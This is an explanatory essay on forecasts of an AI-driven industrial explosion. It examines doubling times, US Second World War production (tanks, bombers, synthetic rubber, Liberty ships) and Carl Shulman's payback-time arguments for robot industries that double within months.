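# How forecasts of an AI industrial explosion use wartime production and catch-up growth

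## What is an industrial explosion, and what does a doubling time measure?

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production driven by automated factories and robots that build more factories and robots. The idea comes from forecasts about artificial intelligence. Several researchers argue that once AI systems can do the work people do, including controlling machines, physical output could double in a year or less. The world economy now takes roughly 15 years to double.

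The phrase "industrial explosion" was in print by March 2025, when *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) included a section on it. In May, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used the phrase as the title of a research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They distinguished an industrial explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. They expected the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but would need years to make millions of robots.

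### How the loop works

A company that builds a second factory identical to its first needs a second workforce to run it. It can hire those workers from other employers, but a whole economy can't expand its workforce that way, and the human population grows by only about 1 percent a year. Machines can accumulate faster than that, but each additional machine is worth less as the number of workers per machine falls. The independent researcher Carl Shulman made this point in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

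Economists often write the relationship as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (factories, machines, buildings), L is labor, A is the level of technology and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses a version of this equation in *GATE* (2025), its model of an economy undergoing automation, with a default α of 0.35. At that value, doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output. The weak return on extra machines helps to explain why economies do not reinvest more than they do. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most reinvestment replaces worn-out capital.

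Full automation would let an economy produce its own labor, L, because factories can make the robots and computer chips that would do the work. In GATE, labor gradually becomes something the economy can accumulate, and the equation approaches Y = A × K, in which output rises in proportion to capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and capital wears out at a rate δ, capital then grows at s × A − δ a year, and this rate does not fall as capital accumulates. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production so that machines can self-replicate would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

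Forethought's paper describes a set of factories whose machines make parts for one another and can reproduce the whole set only by working together, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. This is the second of the paper's three stages, after human workers directed by AI and before nanotechnology. If technology didn't change and resources weren't scarce, the robots would multiply at a constant rate. If robots became twice as easy to make, that rate would double, so the doubling time may be much longer at the start of the process than later on.

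Automation may be incomplete at first. In GATE, the tasks that make up labor are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. Epoch AI gives an example in which unlimited labor on a third of all tasks multiplies output by only 2.25. Binder is less worried, because displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The figures differ mainly because machines do a third of the tasks in Epoch AI's example and 19 in 20 in Binder's. By Binder's reasoning, automating only a third of the tasks would allow just 1.5-fold growth. On either view, the remaining human work limits how far the loop can run more than it limits the loop's early speed.

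### Output, stock and capital base

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Forecasts of an industrial explosion apply the term to at least three quantities. The first is the annual output of a single product, such as the number of robots built in a year. The second is the stock of that product, such as all the robots in existence. The third and broadest is the capital base, which includes every mine, power station, factory, machine and robot that an economy uses to make things, including more capital.

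For annual output, the usual starting point is the annual production multiplier, m, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If the multiplier stays constant, output after t years is m^t times its starting level. Setting m^t equal to 2 and converting to months gives

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

where T is the doubling time in months and ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 2 gives 12 months and a multiplier of 4 gives 6 months. A multiplier of 1.05, about the current growth of the world economy, gives a little over 14 years.

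In an invented example, a manufacturer makes 10,000 warehouse robots in one year and 15,000 in the next. The multiplier is 1.5, so T = 12 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 20.5 months. If 100,000 of these robots were already at work when the first year began, none wears out and the multiplier holds, the stock is 110,000 after one year, 125,000 after two, 147,500 after three and about 181,000 after four. The stock doubles only in the fifth year, while annual output doubles in under two years. Neither figure measures growth in the steel mills and power stations the manufacturer depends on.

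The stock can also double faster than output. When a product is new and few units exist, the stock can double within months even if output is flat. Output and stock double at the same pace only after a long run of steady growth.

Published doubling times for robots vary widely, depending on which robots are counted and whether the figure measures annual output or the total stock. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that annual output was doubling every 6 months. For robotic arms, a much older product, they estimate that annual output doubles about every 8 years. Forethought reports that the world's stock of robots of all kinds took 6 years to double most recently. Denain and Rivière doubt that the 6-month figure is a good guide to the future, because humanoid output started from a tiny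 base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

The most ambitious claims are about the capital base. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half of what it made. The estimate describes an economy in which all industries grow in proportion, so output and the capital base double together. Binder counts physical goods and does not convert them into GDP, because machines that make more machines would lower prices so much that the conversion would be misleading. Binder gives some results as a continuous growth rate g, which replaces ln m in the formula. A rate of 0.8 a year means doubling in about 10 months.

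A payback time is the time a machine takes to produce value equal to its own cost. It is easily confused with a doubling time but can be much shorter. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Binder's automated economy still needs about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what has to double. The mines, mills, power plants and factory buildings must grow too, and they return their cost much more slowly.

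### Growth fed from outside and growth that feeds itself

A production ramp is a rapid rise in the output of one product or industry. A standard example is the American aircraft industry of the 1940s. Its plants drew steel, electric power, machine tools and workers from a much larger economy, and did not have to build the mills and power stations that supplied them. Denain and Rivière describe the wartime cases as redirecting whole national economies, with car factories switched to making military vehicles, and note that output dropped sharply as soon as the demand disappeared.

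Growth of this kind can be very fast while the industry is small compared with its suppliers. An industry that uses 1 percent of a country's steel can double its use six times, to 64 percent, without any increase in steel production. A seventh doubling would take more steel than the country makes. From then on, the industry can grow only as fast as steel production.

A self-reproducing system has to make all of its own inputs. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder explains that steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. All of these have to expand together. The fastest they can grow when the economy reinvests everything is its maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate.

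Doubling quickly also adds to costs. A company that plans to use a factory for ten years can spread the price over ten years of output, but a system that doubles every year has to produce a second factory out of one year's output. Shulman estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that this could raise capital costs tenfold, though he expected cheaper labor, larger scale and better technology to make up the difference. He used wartime industry as a model for making the first large wave of robots from existing plants. He treated it as a separate question how long "a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment" would take to produce its equal.

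Both kinds of growth would probably occur, one after the other. In Binder's account of the transition, investors first outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and robot production climbs from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. A wartime ramp is a reasonable comparison for that early phase, since robot makers would be drawing on a large existing economy, as aircraft makers did. It is a much weaker guide to the later phase, when robots and factories reproduce themselves. A ramp may overstate the speed of self-reproduction because its inputs come from outside the growing industry, or understate it because human workers ran short or a war ended. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their historical cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics, and they mostly set aside the possibility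 of robots building robots.

### Four jobs for a precedent

Forecasters bring past cases into these arguments for several purposes, and a case that serves one of them may be useless for another.

- A precedent can show a one-time jump in output from conversion, which means turning existing plants, tools and workers from one product to another. Shulman's use of the American war economy is of this type. A jump does not establish a growth rate, because a country can convert each car plant to robots only once.
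- It can show a sustained growth rate for a product, with output multiplying year after year. Denain and Rivière treat wartime and recent ramps as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new case will go.
- It can show how long a factory takes to build. Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went up in 168 days, as evidence about construction lag, the delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything. A short lag permits fast growth without guaranteeing it: a factory that takes six months to build may still need several years to produce enough to pay for another.
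- It can show how fast a whole economy has grown. East Asian catch-up growth is the main candidate, meaning fast growth in a poorer economy that invests heavily and adopts methods already in use in richer ones. This is the only one of the four uses that concerns an entire capital base. But those economies relied on human workers and could buy machinery abroad, and even growth of 10 percent a year implies a doubling time of more than seven years.

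### The main forecasts by date

- June 2023: Shulman's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which covers both wartime conversion and the time a robot industry would take to double.
- June 2024: Shulman's interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, with payback times for chips, robots and solar panels.
- March 2025: Epoch AI's GATE, a model of the whole economy in which expanding capital quickly costs extra.
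- May 2025: Forethought's research note, which its authors call rough, on the time the world's stock of robots would take to double.
- April 2026: Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI on the annual output of five types of robot, with people still running the factories.
- 2026: Binder's series on the self-reproduction of a whole automated economy, which had begun by early May and runs at least as far as *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, and the shorter essay of August 11 for general readers.

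## What happened when American industry converted to war production?

American car makers produced no military equipment in the years just before the Second World War, but by July 1942 about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense. Both figures come from *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history of the changeover for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defense research institute. Forecasters have this episode in mind when they suggest converting car plants to make robots. For tanks and bombers, however, the government mostly paid for new plants instead of converting existing ones, and the car companies contributed engineers, managers and experience of mass production.

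### A slow start, then a ban on cars

The American car industry made 2.5 million passenger cars in 1938, while the rest of the world made 1.5 million. In 1940 it employed about 516,000 people and used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. Congress had already begun to prepare manufacturers for war work through "educational orders", contracts under which a company studied a weapon, suggested design changes and tested its production methods. Only two of these orders covered tanks, and Wanek finds that neither did much to prepare the industry.

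After Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in 1940, US defense spending rose from $3.6 billion that year to $17.8 billion in 1941. Car makers were slow to take on defense work, because their sales were recovering from the Depression and the tools and factories needed to make weapons would be of little use to them afterward. Only 8 percent of the industry's workers had moved to defense jobs by 1940. President Roosevelt's production agencies could negotiate with companies but had little power to direct them. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the effort, persuaded the car makers to cut production by about 20 percent from August 1941. A rival agency wanted a 50 percent cut, and the two sides settled on a compulsory cut of 43 percent over the year to July 1942.

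The United States had done very little of its war production when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to the economic historian Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the country had by then spent barely 5 percent of its real defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war, and manufacturers had completed only one in 12 of the aircraft they would build.

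The attack ended the bargaining, and in January 1942 the new War Production Board, at its first meeting, ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. On February 13 the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, told trade-press editors why industry had to convert, at a conference transcribed in the board's *Converting Industry* (1942). By the end of the year about 60 orders restricted the production of nearly 1,000 consumer products.

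The orders released materials as well as factory space. Car makers had used 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939, and tank makers could use that steel without anyone building another mill. Still, in November 1942 more than 10,000 tanks were behind schedule for lack of steel tracks.

### What the car makers could reuse

Early estimates of how much car-plant capacity could switch to war production ran from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's figures near the bottom. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. A Senate committee noted that the companies changed their position only after the restrictions made it impossible to keep building cars. The low estimates may therefore have reflected their interests as much as technical limits.

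As of October 1941, car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new plants that the government would build and pay for, and 38 percent in converted car plants. These plans predate the ban on car production, so the 38 percent may understate what conversion eventually contributed.

Car plants were easiest to reuse when the new product resembled a car. Companies made trucks, jeeps, and many tank and aircraft components in existing plants. Assembling a whole tank or bomber required a larger, reinforced building and a different layout.

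Tools were a problem even where floor space was available. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and still had only three-quarters of them in late 1943, almost two years after the United States entered the war.

Machine tools cut and shape the metal parts of other machines, so they were the closest thing in the 1940s economy to the self-reproducing equipment in the forecasts. In 1940 about 200 small firms, with fewer than 100 employees each on average, made most of the machine tools American industry used. Delivery times grew to between six and 12 months as every defense industry placed orders at once. Many toolmakers did not want to expand, because they feared bankruptcy if the orders stopped. Some customers made the shortage worse by hoarding tools they weren't using.

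The government dealt with this reluctance by taking on most of the financial risk. From August 1940 its Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories that the government owned and private companies operated for a fixed fee. The corporation financed $1.53 billion of facilities for the War Department, half of it ($767 million) for projects with car makers. It also bought machine tools before contractors had asked for them, starting with $235 million in May 1941 and peaking at $1.36 billion in 1942. When nobody could predict what a weapon would cost, the army often agreed to reimburse the manufacturer's approved expenses and add a fixed fee.

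### How long volume production took

The timeline is clearest for tanks. When Germany attacked in the west in 1940, the US Army had 28 modern tanks ready for combat. The Army first turned to locomotive makers, but Knudsen thought they were set up to build only a few specialized machines at a time, so he went to Chrysler. He proposed an entirely new plant, partly because tanks needed a different layout from cars and partly because the government was not yet willing to restrict car production.

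Construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal took about seven months, from September 1940 to April 1941, but the plant was not fully operational until early 1942. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialized fixtures to start making its first model, the M3, and had barely begun production when the army replaced it with the M4 Sherman.

The United States built 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output grew about sixfold in 1942 but only 18 percent in 1943. The 16 tank factories could make 7,705 tanks a month in 1943, but monthly output peaked at about 4,000 because the army had cut its requirements, and four of the factories closed by the end of the year. Average growth over the whole period therefore combines a year in which new plants were coming into use with a year in which lower army requirements held output down. The Detroit arsenal and another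 new government plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, built 40 percent of all American tanks in the war.

Willow Run, the Michigan plant where Ford made B-24 heavy bombers, is the most famous case of a car company turning to aircraft. Ford built the plant new, on farmland, as HistClo's *World War II* recounts. The company applied its car-making method of using expensive tooling to make a long run of identical products, which was difficult because the B-24's design kept changing.

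According to Wanek, 372 changes to the initial design took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Later changes to the gun turret in the nose took another 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 of retooling. The total was about 600,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people. Ford limited the disruption by building the bombers in blocks, finishing a set number to the old design while its engineers prepared the production layout for the next one. Crews also modified finished aircraft in the field so that the assembly line could keep running, an approach Knudsen favored. Cummings highlights this approach in *People, ideas, machines X*, drawing on a popular history of war production.

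Willow Run is therefore better evidence that a car company can learn to mass-produce a complicated machine than that a car plant can be converted to build aircraft. Companies mass-producing robots while the designs were still improving would face a similar choice between building more robots and building the latest model.

### Synthetic rubber

The rubber program had much less industry to convert. By April 1942 Japan had stopped nearly all shipments of natural rubber to the United States, which produced almost none of its own. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* lists stockpiling, growing guayule (a desert shrub that yields rubber) and making synthetic rubber as the ways to reduce the risk of such a cutoff.

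Denain and Rivière find that the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge amounts of government capital and wartime urgency. It also had the steepest ramp of their six main cases, with output growing 4.65-fold a year. Both are possible because an industry that starts near zero can multiply its output several times over and still be small. An annual multiplier alone therefore does not show how long a country must wait for a useful quantity.

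### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo ship that American yards built in larger numbers than any other class of ship before it. Its origins lay in a British mission of September 1940, which came to the United States to order 60 freighters to replace those that German submarines were sinking. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade* adds that builders at Richmond, California, completed some ships before the shipyard itself was complete. The US Maritime Commission began its own emergency program in 1941. Over four years 16 yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, according to Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

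Traditional shipbuilders did most of the assembly on the ways, the berths from which ships are launched, and riveted individual pieces of steel into place. Liberty yards welded the hull and put together large sections elsewhere, some weighing 45 tons, before lifting them onto the ship. This let more people work on a ship at once, and in better conditions. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, estimates that workers had assembled about 80 percent of a ship's steel before they laid the keel.

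Prefabrication makes the ships' famous building times hard to interpret. The time from keel laying to launch leaves out earlier work on the prefabricated sections, so a yard could shorten it by moving work off the ways. Labor hours are a better measure because they can include work in the shops as well as on the ways. The hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose 2.2-fold, or by about 30 percent a year. In the US economy as a whole, output per hour grew by an average of about 2.4 percent a year between 1909 and 1961.

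Economists have long used the ships as a standard example of learning by doing, the idea that producers become more efficient as they gain experience. They usually express it as a learning curve:

h = h₁ × N^(−b)

where h is the labor needed for the latest ship, h₁ is the labor needed for the first, N is the number of ships built so far and b measures the speed of learning. Each doubling of N reduces the hours by the same proportion. If b were 0.3, for example, each doubling would cut them by about 19 percent.

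As N rose, the wartime yards also added cranes and other equipment, moved more of the assembly into shops and adjusted their standards. Fitting this curve using only the number of ships would therefore count the effects of all these changes as effects of experience.

Thompson found records in the National Archives that earlier researchers had not used. In the 1997 version of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the program, and found a strong association between rising output per worker and rising capital per worker. Quality also fell as output per worker rose. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. In the 2001 published article, Thompson reported that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to the new data on capital, and that the yards had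 achieved part of their measured productivity gain by building lower-quality ships.

Thompson still finds a role for learning. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimates that the shipyards lost much less of their know-how over time than earlier researchers had thought, and perhaps none of it.

The dispute affects how much a forecaster can infer from wartime shipbuilding. Workers and managers gain experience as they produce, so a new robot industry would probably gain it too. But the shipyards got their extra cranes and welding equipment from the rest of the economy, while a self-reproducing economy would have to make its own.

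### Did mobilization make factories more productive?

Field argues that the war made American manufacturing less efficient, contrary to the general view that the Liberty ships helped to form. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) explains that total manufacturing output rose substantially, but that productivity means output relative to the labor and capital used.

Field calculates total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain:

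productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

Field estimates that capital in manufacturing grew by 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. Manufacturers were using much more equipment per worker, but output per hour of work hardly grew. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labor and capital combined, fell by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941.

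The wartime figures are worse. Field (2023) estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that manufacturing productivity fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, which adds up to nearly a fifth over the four years. Field mainly blames the sudden change in what factories made. From 1942, factories also faced shortages, hoarded materials, and often had to stop and restart production. The government gave efficiency a low priority.

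These estimates depend on how one values weapons. Roughly 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price. Field uses consumer prices to adjust output for inflation, and accepts that this may be inappropriate for bombers but thinks the alternatives may be worse. Official statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944 the Federal Reserve was estimating more than half of its industrial production index from hours worked, marked up for assumed gains in productivity.

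Field has more confidence in the comparison between 1941 and 1948, since both were largely peacetime years, but that comparison does not measure how well factories ran at the height of the war. The economist Robert Gordon is still not convinced by Field's argument.

The best evidence on the other side comes from aircraft plants. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) used archival records of individual production lines to test whether greater demand raised productivity. Simply comparing plants with more and fewer orders could mislead, because the government may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving. Most earlier evidence of wartime learning has this weakness, according to Ilzetzki's 2023 summary of the paper. Ilzetzki therefore relied on changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more aircraft for a particular role, the plants making that type received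 more orders for reasons unrelated to their efficiency.

Productivity rose in response, mostly in plants that were already close to full capacity. Those plants improved their production methods, outsourced some work and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity could use more of it instead.

In preliminary results from 2021, Ilzetzki estimated that productivity rose by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in demand. If that relationship held for large changes, a doubling of demand would have raised productivity by about 15 percent. A plant that doubled its aircraft output would still have needed about 74 percent more labor, capital and other inputs, so most of the extra aircraft would have come from added resources.

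Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Ilzetzki follows individual production lines, while Field's figures cover all of manufacturing, including the disruption from moving from one product to another.

Field illustrates the difference with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at a falling cost, stops to retool, then builds B-29s, which cost much more at first but also get cheaper over time. An observer would see costs falling at almost every moment. Whether the economy became more productive overall depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. Actual B-29s cost about three times as much on average, and no market existed to show whether they were three times as useful.

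Plants converted to make robots could follow the same pattern, with a loss at the changeover and rapid improvement afterward, but the gains might not carry over to the next product. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field argued that the mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance after the war, because the country never again made that mix of goods.

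### How fast the wider economy grew

Industries that supplied the war effort expanded much more slowly than the output of particular weapons. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* reports that US electricity demand rose by 68 percent between 1939 and 1945, and that the government had to intervene to prevent shortages. That is about 9 percent a year, or a doubling time of eight years.

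| Quantity | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks built per year | 1941 to 1942 | About sixfold in one year |
| Tanks built per year | 1942 to 1943 | 18 percent in one year |
| Liberty ship output per labor hour | December 1941 to December 1944 | About 30 percent a year |
| Electricity demand | 1939 to 1945 | About 9 percent a year |
| Manufacturing capital | 1941 to 1948 | 6.75 percent a year |
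| Manufacturing productivity | 1941 to 1948 | Minus 1.4 percent a year |

Manufacturing capital comes closest to the capital base that Binder and others want to forecast. At 6.75 percent a year, it would double in about ten years. It probably grew faster during the war itself. By Field's estimate, government-owned plants and equipment equaled 8 percent of the privately owned stock in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. If the private stock had stayed the same size, total manufacturing capital would have grown by about 12 percent a year over those three years, a rate that doubles it in a little over six years.

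An economy could exceed these rates. The United States was trying to win a war, so its new factories mostly made weapons, which produce nothing. A country that put the same effort into machine tools and power stations would have expanded its capital faster.

### Which of these cases the forecasters cite

Several of the main forecasts leave out Liberty ships, despite the ships' place in the history of war production. Denain and Rivière do not mention them in the main text of their robot report, which uses fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber as its American wartime cases. Forethought's research note and Binder's August 2026 essay do not mention them either.

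Forecasts more often use car plants as their example. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd notes that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years, and suggests that car factories could similarly switch to robots. Todd starts from world production of 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each, and assumes that a robot weighs 80 kilograms. Converting half of that car production by weight would yield about 840 million robots a year.

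The calculation shows that the car industry handles enough material. It leaves out the main causes of car makers' delays in the 1940s, which were specialized tools, unsuitable buildings and unsettled designs. A robot resembles a car more than a bomber does, so the delays might be shorter, but the wartime record gives little reason to assume that most of a plant's equipment would carry over.

In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up* on the discussion forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used aircraft instead. Kokotajlo had the impression that American production of combat planes grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. From this Kokotajlo guessed that the number of humanoid robots built each year might also grow about tenfold annually if people ran the effort and treated it as urgently as a world war. Kokotajlo called these "wild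 guesses".

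## How does Carl Shulman get from car plants to robots that double within months?

Todd presented the car-factory calculation as familiar to people who had followed Carl Shulman's work. Shulman had argued in June 2023, speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that existing factories could make a billion robots a year, using the car industry and the Second World War as evidence. He based his further claim, that a robot industry could double within months, on wages, prices and the cost of factories, not on the war.

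Shulman assumes that AI systems have already overtaken the best human researchers and can control any machine skillfully, so the economy has enough intelligence but too few bodies to do physical work. He thought hands would be the scarcest part. Manufacturers can make robot hands, but only in small, expensive batches, partly because the hands lack software that could make good use of them.

### From 60 million cars to a billion robots

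Shulman compared the robot industry with the car industry. Robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, the better ones cost about $50,000, and the industry earned tens of billions of dollars. Car makers produced more than 60 million cars a year and earned over $2 trillion. If they built the same total mass of robots instead of cars, he said, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

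Shulman gave no weights, but his numbers are consistent with robots that weigh about as much as a large adult. At 1,500 kilograms per car, the figure Todd later used, 60 million cars weigh 90 million metric tons, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots.

The prices are harder to reconcile. The car industry's $2 trillion, spread over a billion robots, is $2,000 each. If a humanoid cost $50,000, as much as one of the better industrial robots, a billion of them would cost $50 trillion. Shulman put the car industry at 2 or 3 percent of the economy, so $50 trillion would be between half and three-quarters of world output. He conceded that cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but on these figures the difference is about 25-fold. Making a billion robots a year would therefore require much lower costs as well as a change of product.

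Shulman cites the American war economy as evidence that industry can change products on this scale. He said that conversion took several years, increased military production enormously, and happened "without the aid of superhuman intelligence and management". The wartime record supports a weaker version of this claim, because new plants paid for by the government made most of the tanks and bombers.

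The remark about management is a reason to expect AI to do better than the planners of the 1940s, but it does not show how much better, and Shulman's timetable depends on that. He expected robots to overtake human hands and feet in less than a year. A billion robots working 168 hours a week would put in as many hours as 4.2 billion people working 40, so one year of production at the full rate might be enough. But if car makers needed several years to reach that rate, robots would overtake people years later than he expected. His timetable therefore assumes that AI would make conversion several times faster than it was in the war.

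Shulman suggested that the extra speed might come from AI systems guiding human workers. He argued that factory workers spend much of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to do, and only a small part of it moving their hands. An AI system could do the looking and deciding through a smartphone and headset, and direct an untrained person more skillfully than any human instructor. Such guidance might have saved Ford some of the hours it spent revising its bomber, but it is less clear that it would have produced the machine tools Chrysler was waiting for.

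### AI coaching and the step to ten billion

Shulman then imagined a robot industry ten times the size of the present car industry, making 10 billion humanoid robots a year. He estimated that this industry would equal about a third of today's economy. The robots would contain ten times as much material as the world's cars do now, so mines and mills would also have to expand, which converting car plants would not accomplish.

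The labor would come from people whose office jobs AI had taken over. Shulman guessed that physical hand motions make up about 10 percent of the work people do. A rich country that moved its other workers to physical tasks could therefore increase its manual labor roughly tenfold.

He expected a second gain in poorer countries. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He argued that if an AI coach supplied the missing skills, workers everywhere could approach the productivity of those in rich countries, and output could rise fivefold or tenfold.

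This resembles catch-up growth, except that Shulman's figure leaves out the time investment takes. He said the figure held "on a naive view if you ignore the delay of capital adjustment", meaning the delay in building tools for the newly skilled workers.

The production equation used in GATE shows roughly how much the delay matters. If coaching made each worker as productive as five of today's workers while the stock of machines stayed the same, then with α at 0.35, output would rise by a factor of 5^0.65, or about 2.8. If each worker became as productive as ten, output would rise about 4.5-fold. The rest of the gain would come only as machines were added. Shulman also starts from the present income gap between countries, which shows how much room there is for growth but not how quickly a country can close the gap.

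### Where the doubling time comes from

Shulman estimated the doubling time from payback times. He started with AI chips: one that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour pays for itself within weeks. For robots, he started from a human factory worker who earns $50,000 a year. A machine as good as the best workers, running all the time, might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work in a year. If it cost $50,000 and did $300,000 of work a year, it would pay for itself in two months.

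Patel pointed out that this was a financial return. Shulman agreed that the financial and physical returns would diverge, and said he was using the financial return as a way to approach the physical one. Wages are high partly because skilled workers are scarce, and billions of robots would end that scarcity. The amount of materials, machine time and robot labor needed to make another robot would not fall just because wages did.

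He then made two adjustments. One was to raise capital costs tenfold, to account for paying for a factory out of one year's production instead of ten. Manufacturers normally spread the cost of equipment over only about five years, so by the same reasoning the increase would be fivefold, which puts ten near the top of the range.

The other adjustment lowers costs. Shulman expected larger scale and the replacement of human thinking to make robots at least ten times cheaper, from $50,000 to perhaps $5,000 each. Better technology and closer supervision would help further. He concluded that the savings would offset the higher capital costs and that the robot industry would double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

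A simple formula shows how much depends on the savings:

T = 12 × (10 × C) / (s × V)

Here T is the payback time in months, C is the robot's present cost, V is the value of its work in a year and s is the factor by which savings reduce the cost. The 10 is Shulman's increase in capital costs. Applying it to the robot's entire cost is harsh, because some of that cost is materials. With C at $50,000, the results are:

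| Savings factor | Payback if a year's work is worth $300,000 | Payback if a year's work is worth $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no savings) | 20 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 5 | 4 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 2 months | 1 year |

If a robot's work is worth $300,000 a year, costs have to fall by only 40 percent, rather than tenfold, for the payback time to drop below a year. The result is more sensitive to the value of that work. If robots became so common that a year of their work was worth only what an ordinary factory worker earns today, even a tenfold saving would leave a payback time of a year. This would happen just as the industry began to reproduce itself.

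In the interview, Shulman listed where the savings would come from but did not estimate them separately or cite data for them. The tenfold figure is therefore an assumption, though it has some outside support. Todd notes that the cost of solar energy fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of production. If robots followed the same pattern, going from 500,000 a year to a billion would take 11 doublings and cut the cost of each robot by a factor of about 12. Todd also gives a range of 5 to 40 percent for other industries. At 5 percent, the same expansion would cut the cost by less than half, and at 40 percent, by a factor of more than 200. The dispute over learning in the Liberty shipyards is another reason for caution about such curves.

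A payback calculation also leaves out the time it takes to build a factory and get it running. If that took a year, the industry could not double in months, no matter how cheap its robots were, unless it kept finding existing plants to convert.

### The benchmarks from 2024

In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Shulman tested the argument against a real company's accounts. TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion from one year's sales, it would need revenue of about $170 billion, which means raising prices to about 2.4 times their current level. The true figure is slightly lower because current prices already cover some wear on the plant.

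An AI chip that costs $30,000 and does work worth $100 an hour pays for itself in 300 hours. At 2.4 times that price, it would take about 730 hours, or a month of continuous work. Shulman concluded that chip makers could afford to build plants for a short burst of production, which would normally be wasteful.

This is firmer evidence than the tenfold multiplier because it starts from actual figures in a capital-intensive industry. But it covers only TSMC's own plant. TSMC's equipment suppliers would also have to expand, and Shulman had told Patel that some parts of chip-making machines come from a single specialized supplier.

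Shulman's benchmark for energy was the energy payback time of solar panels, which is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. This was already under a year for the best panels, and about two-thirds of a year for some designs in equatorial deserts. As with factories, rapid growth makes the payback time longer, because the industry would have to supply the energy to build a panel factory at the start. Analysts normally spread that energy over all the panels the factory will ever make.

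Shulman expected better technology to more than make up for this. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 per watt by 2024, and he thought another tenfold improvement was within physical limits. A tenfold cut would bring eight months down to about 24 days. Allowing for the energy used in new factories, he estimated a doubling time for energy of about one month.

The two-thirds of a year figure comes from studies of existing panels, but the one-month figure is a forecast about panels nobody has made. The price history is an indirect guide to energy use, because a panel can become cheaper without taking proportionally less energy to make. The fall in price took about 70 years, and at the same average pace another tenfold fall would take a little over 20 years. Shulman expected AI to shorten this by supplying far more research effort.

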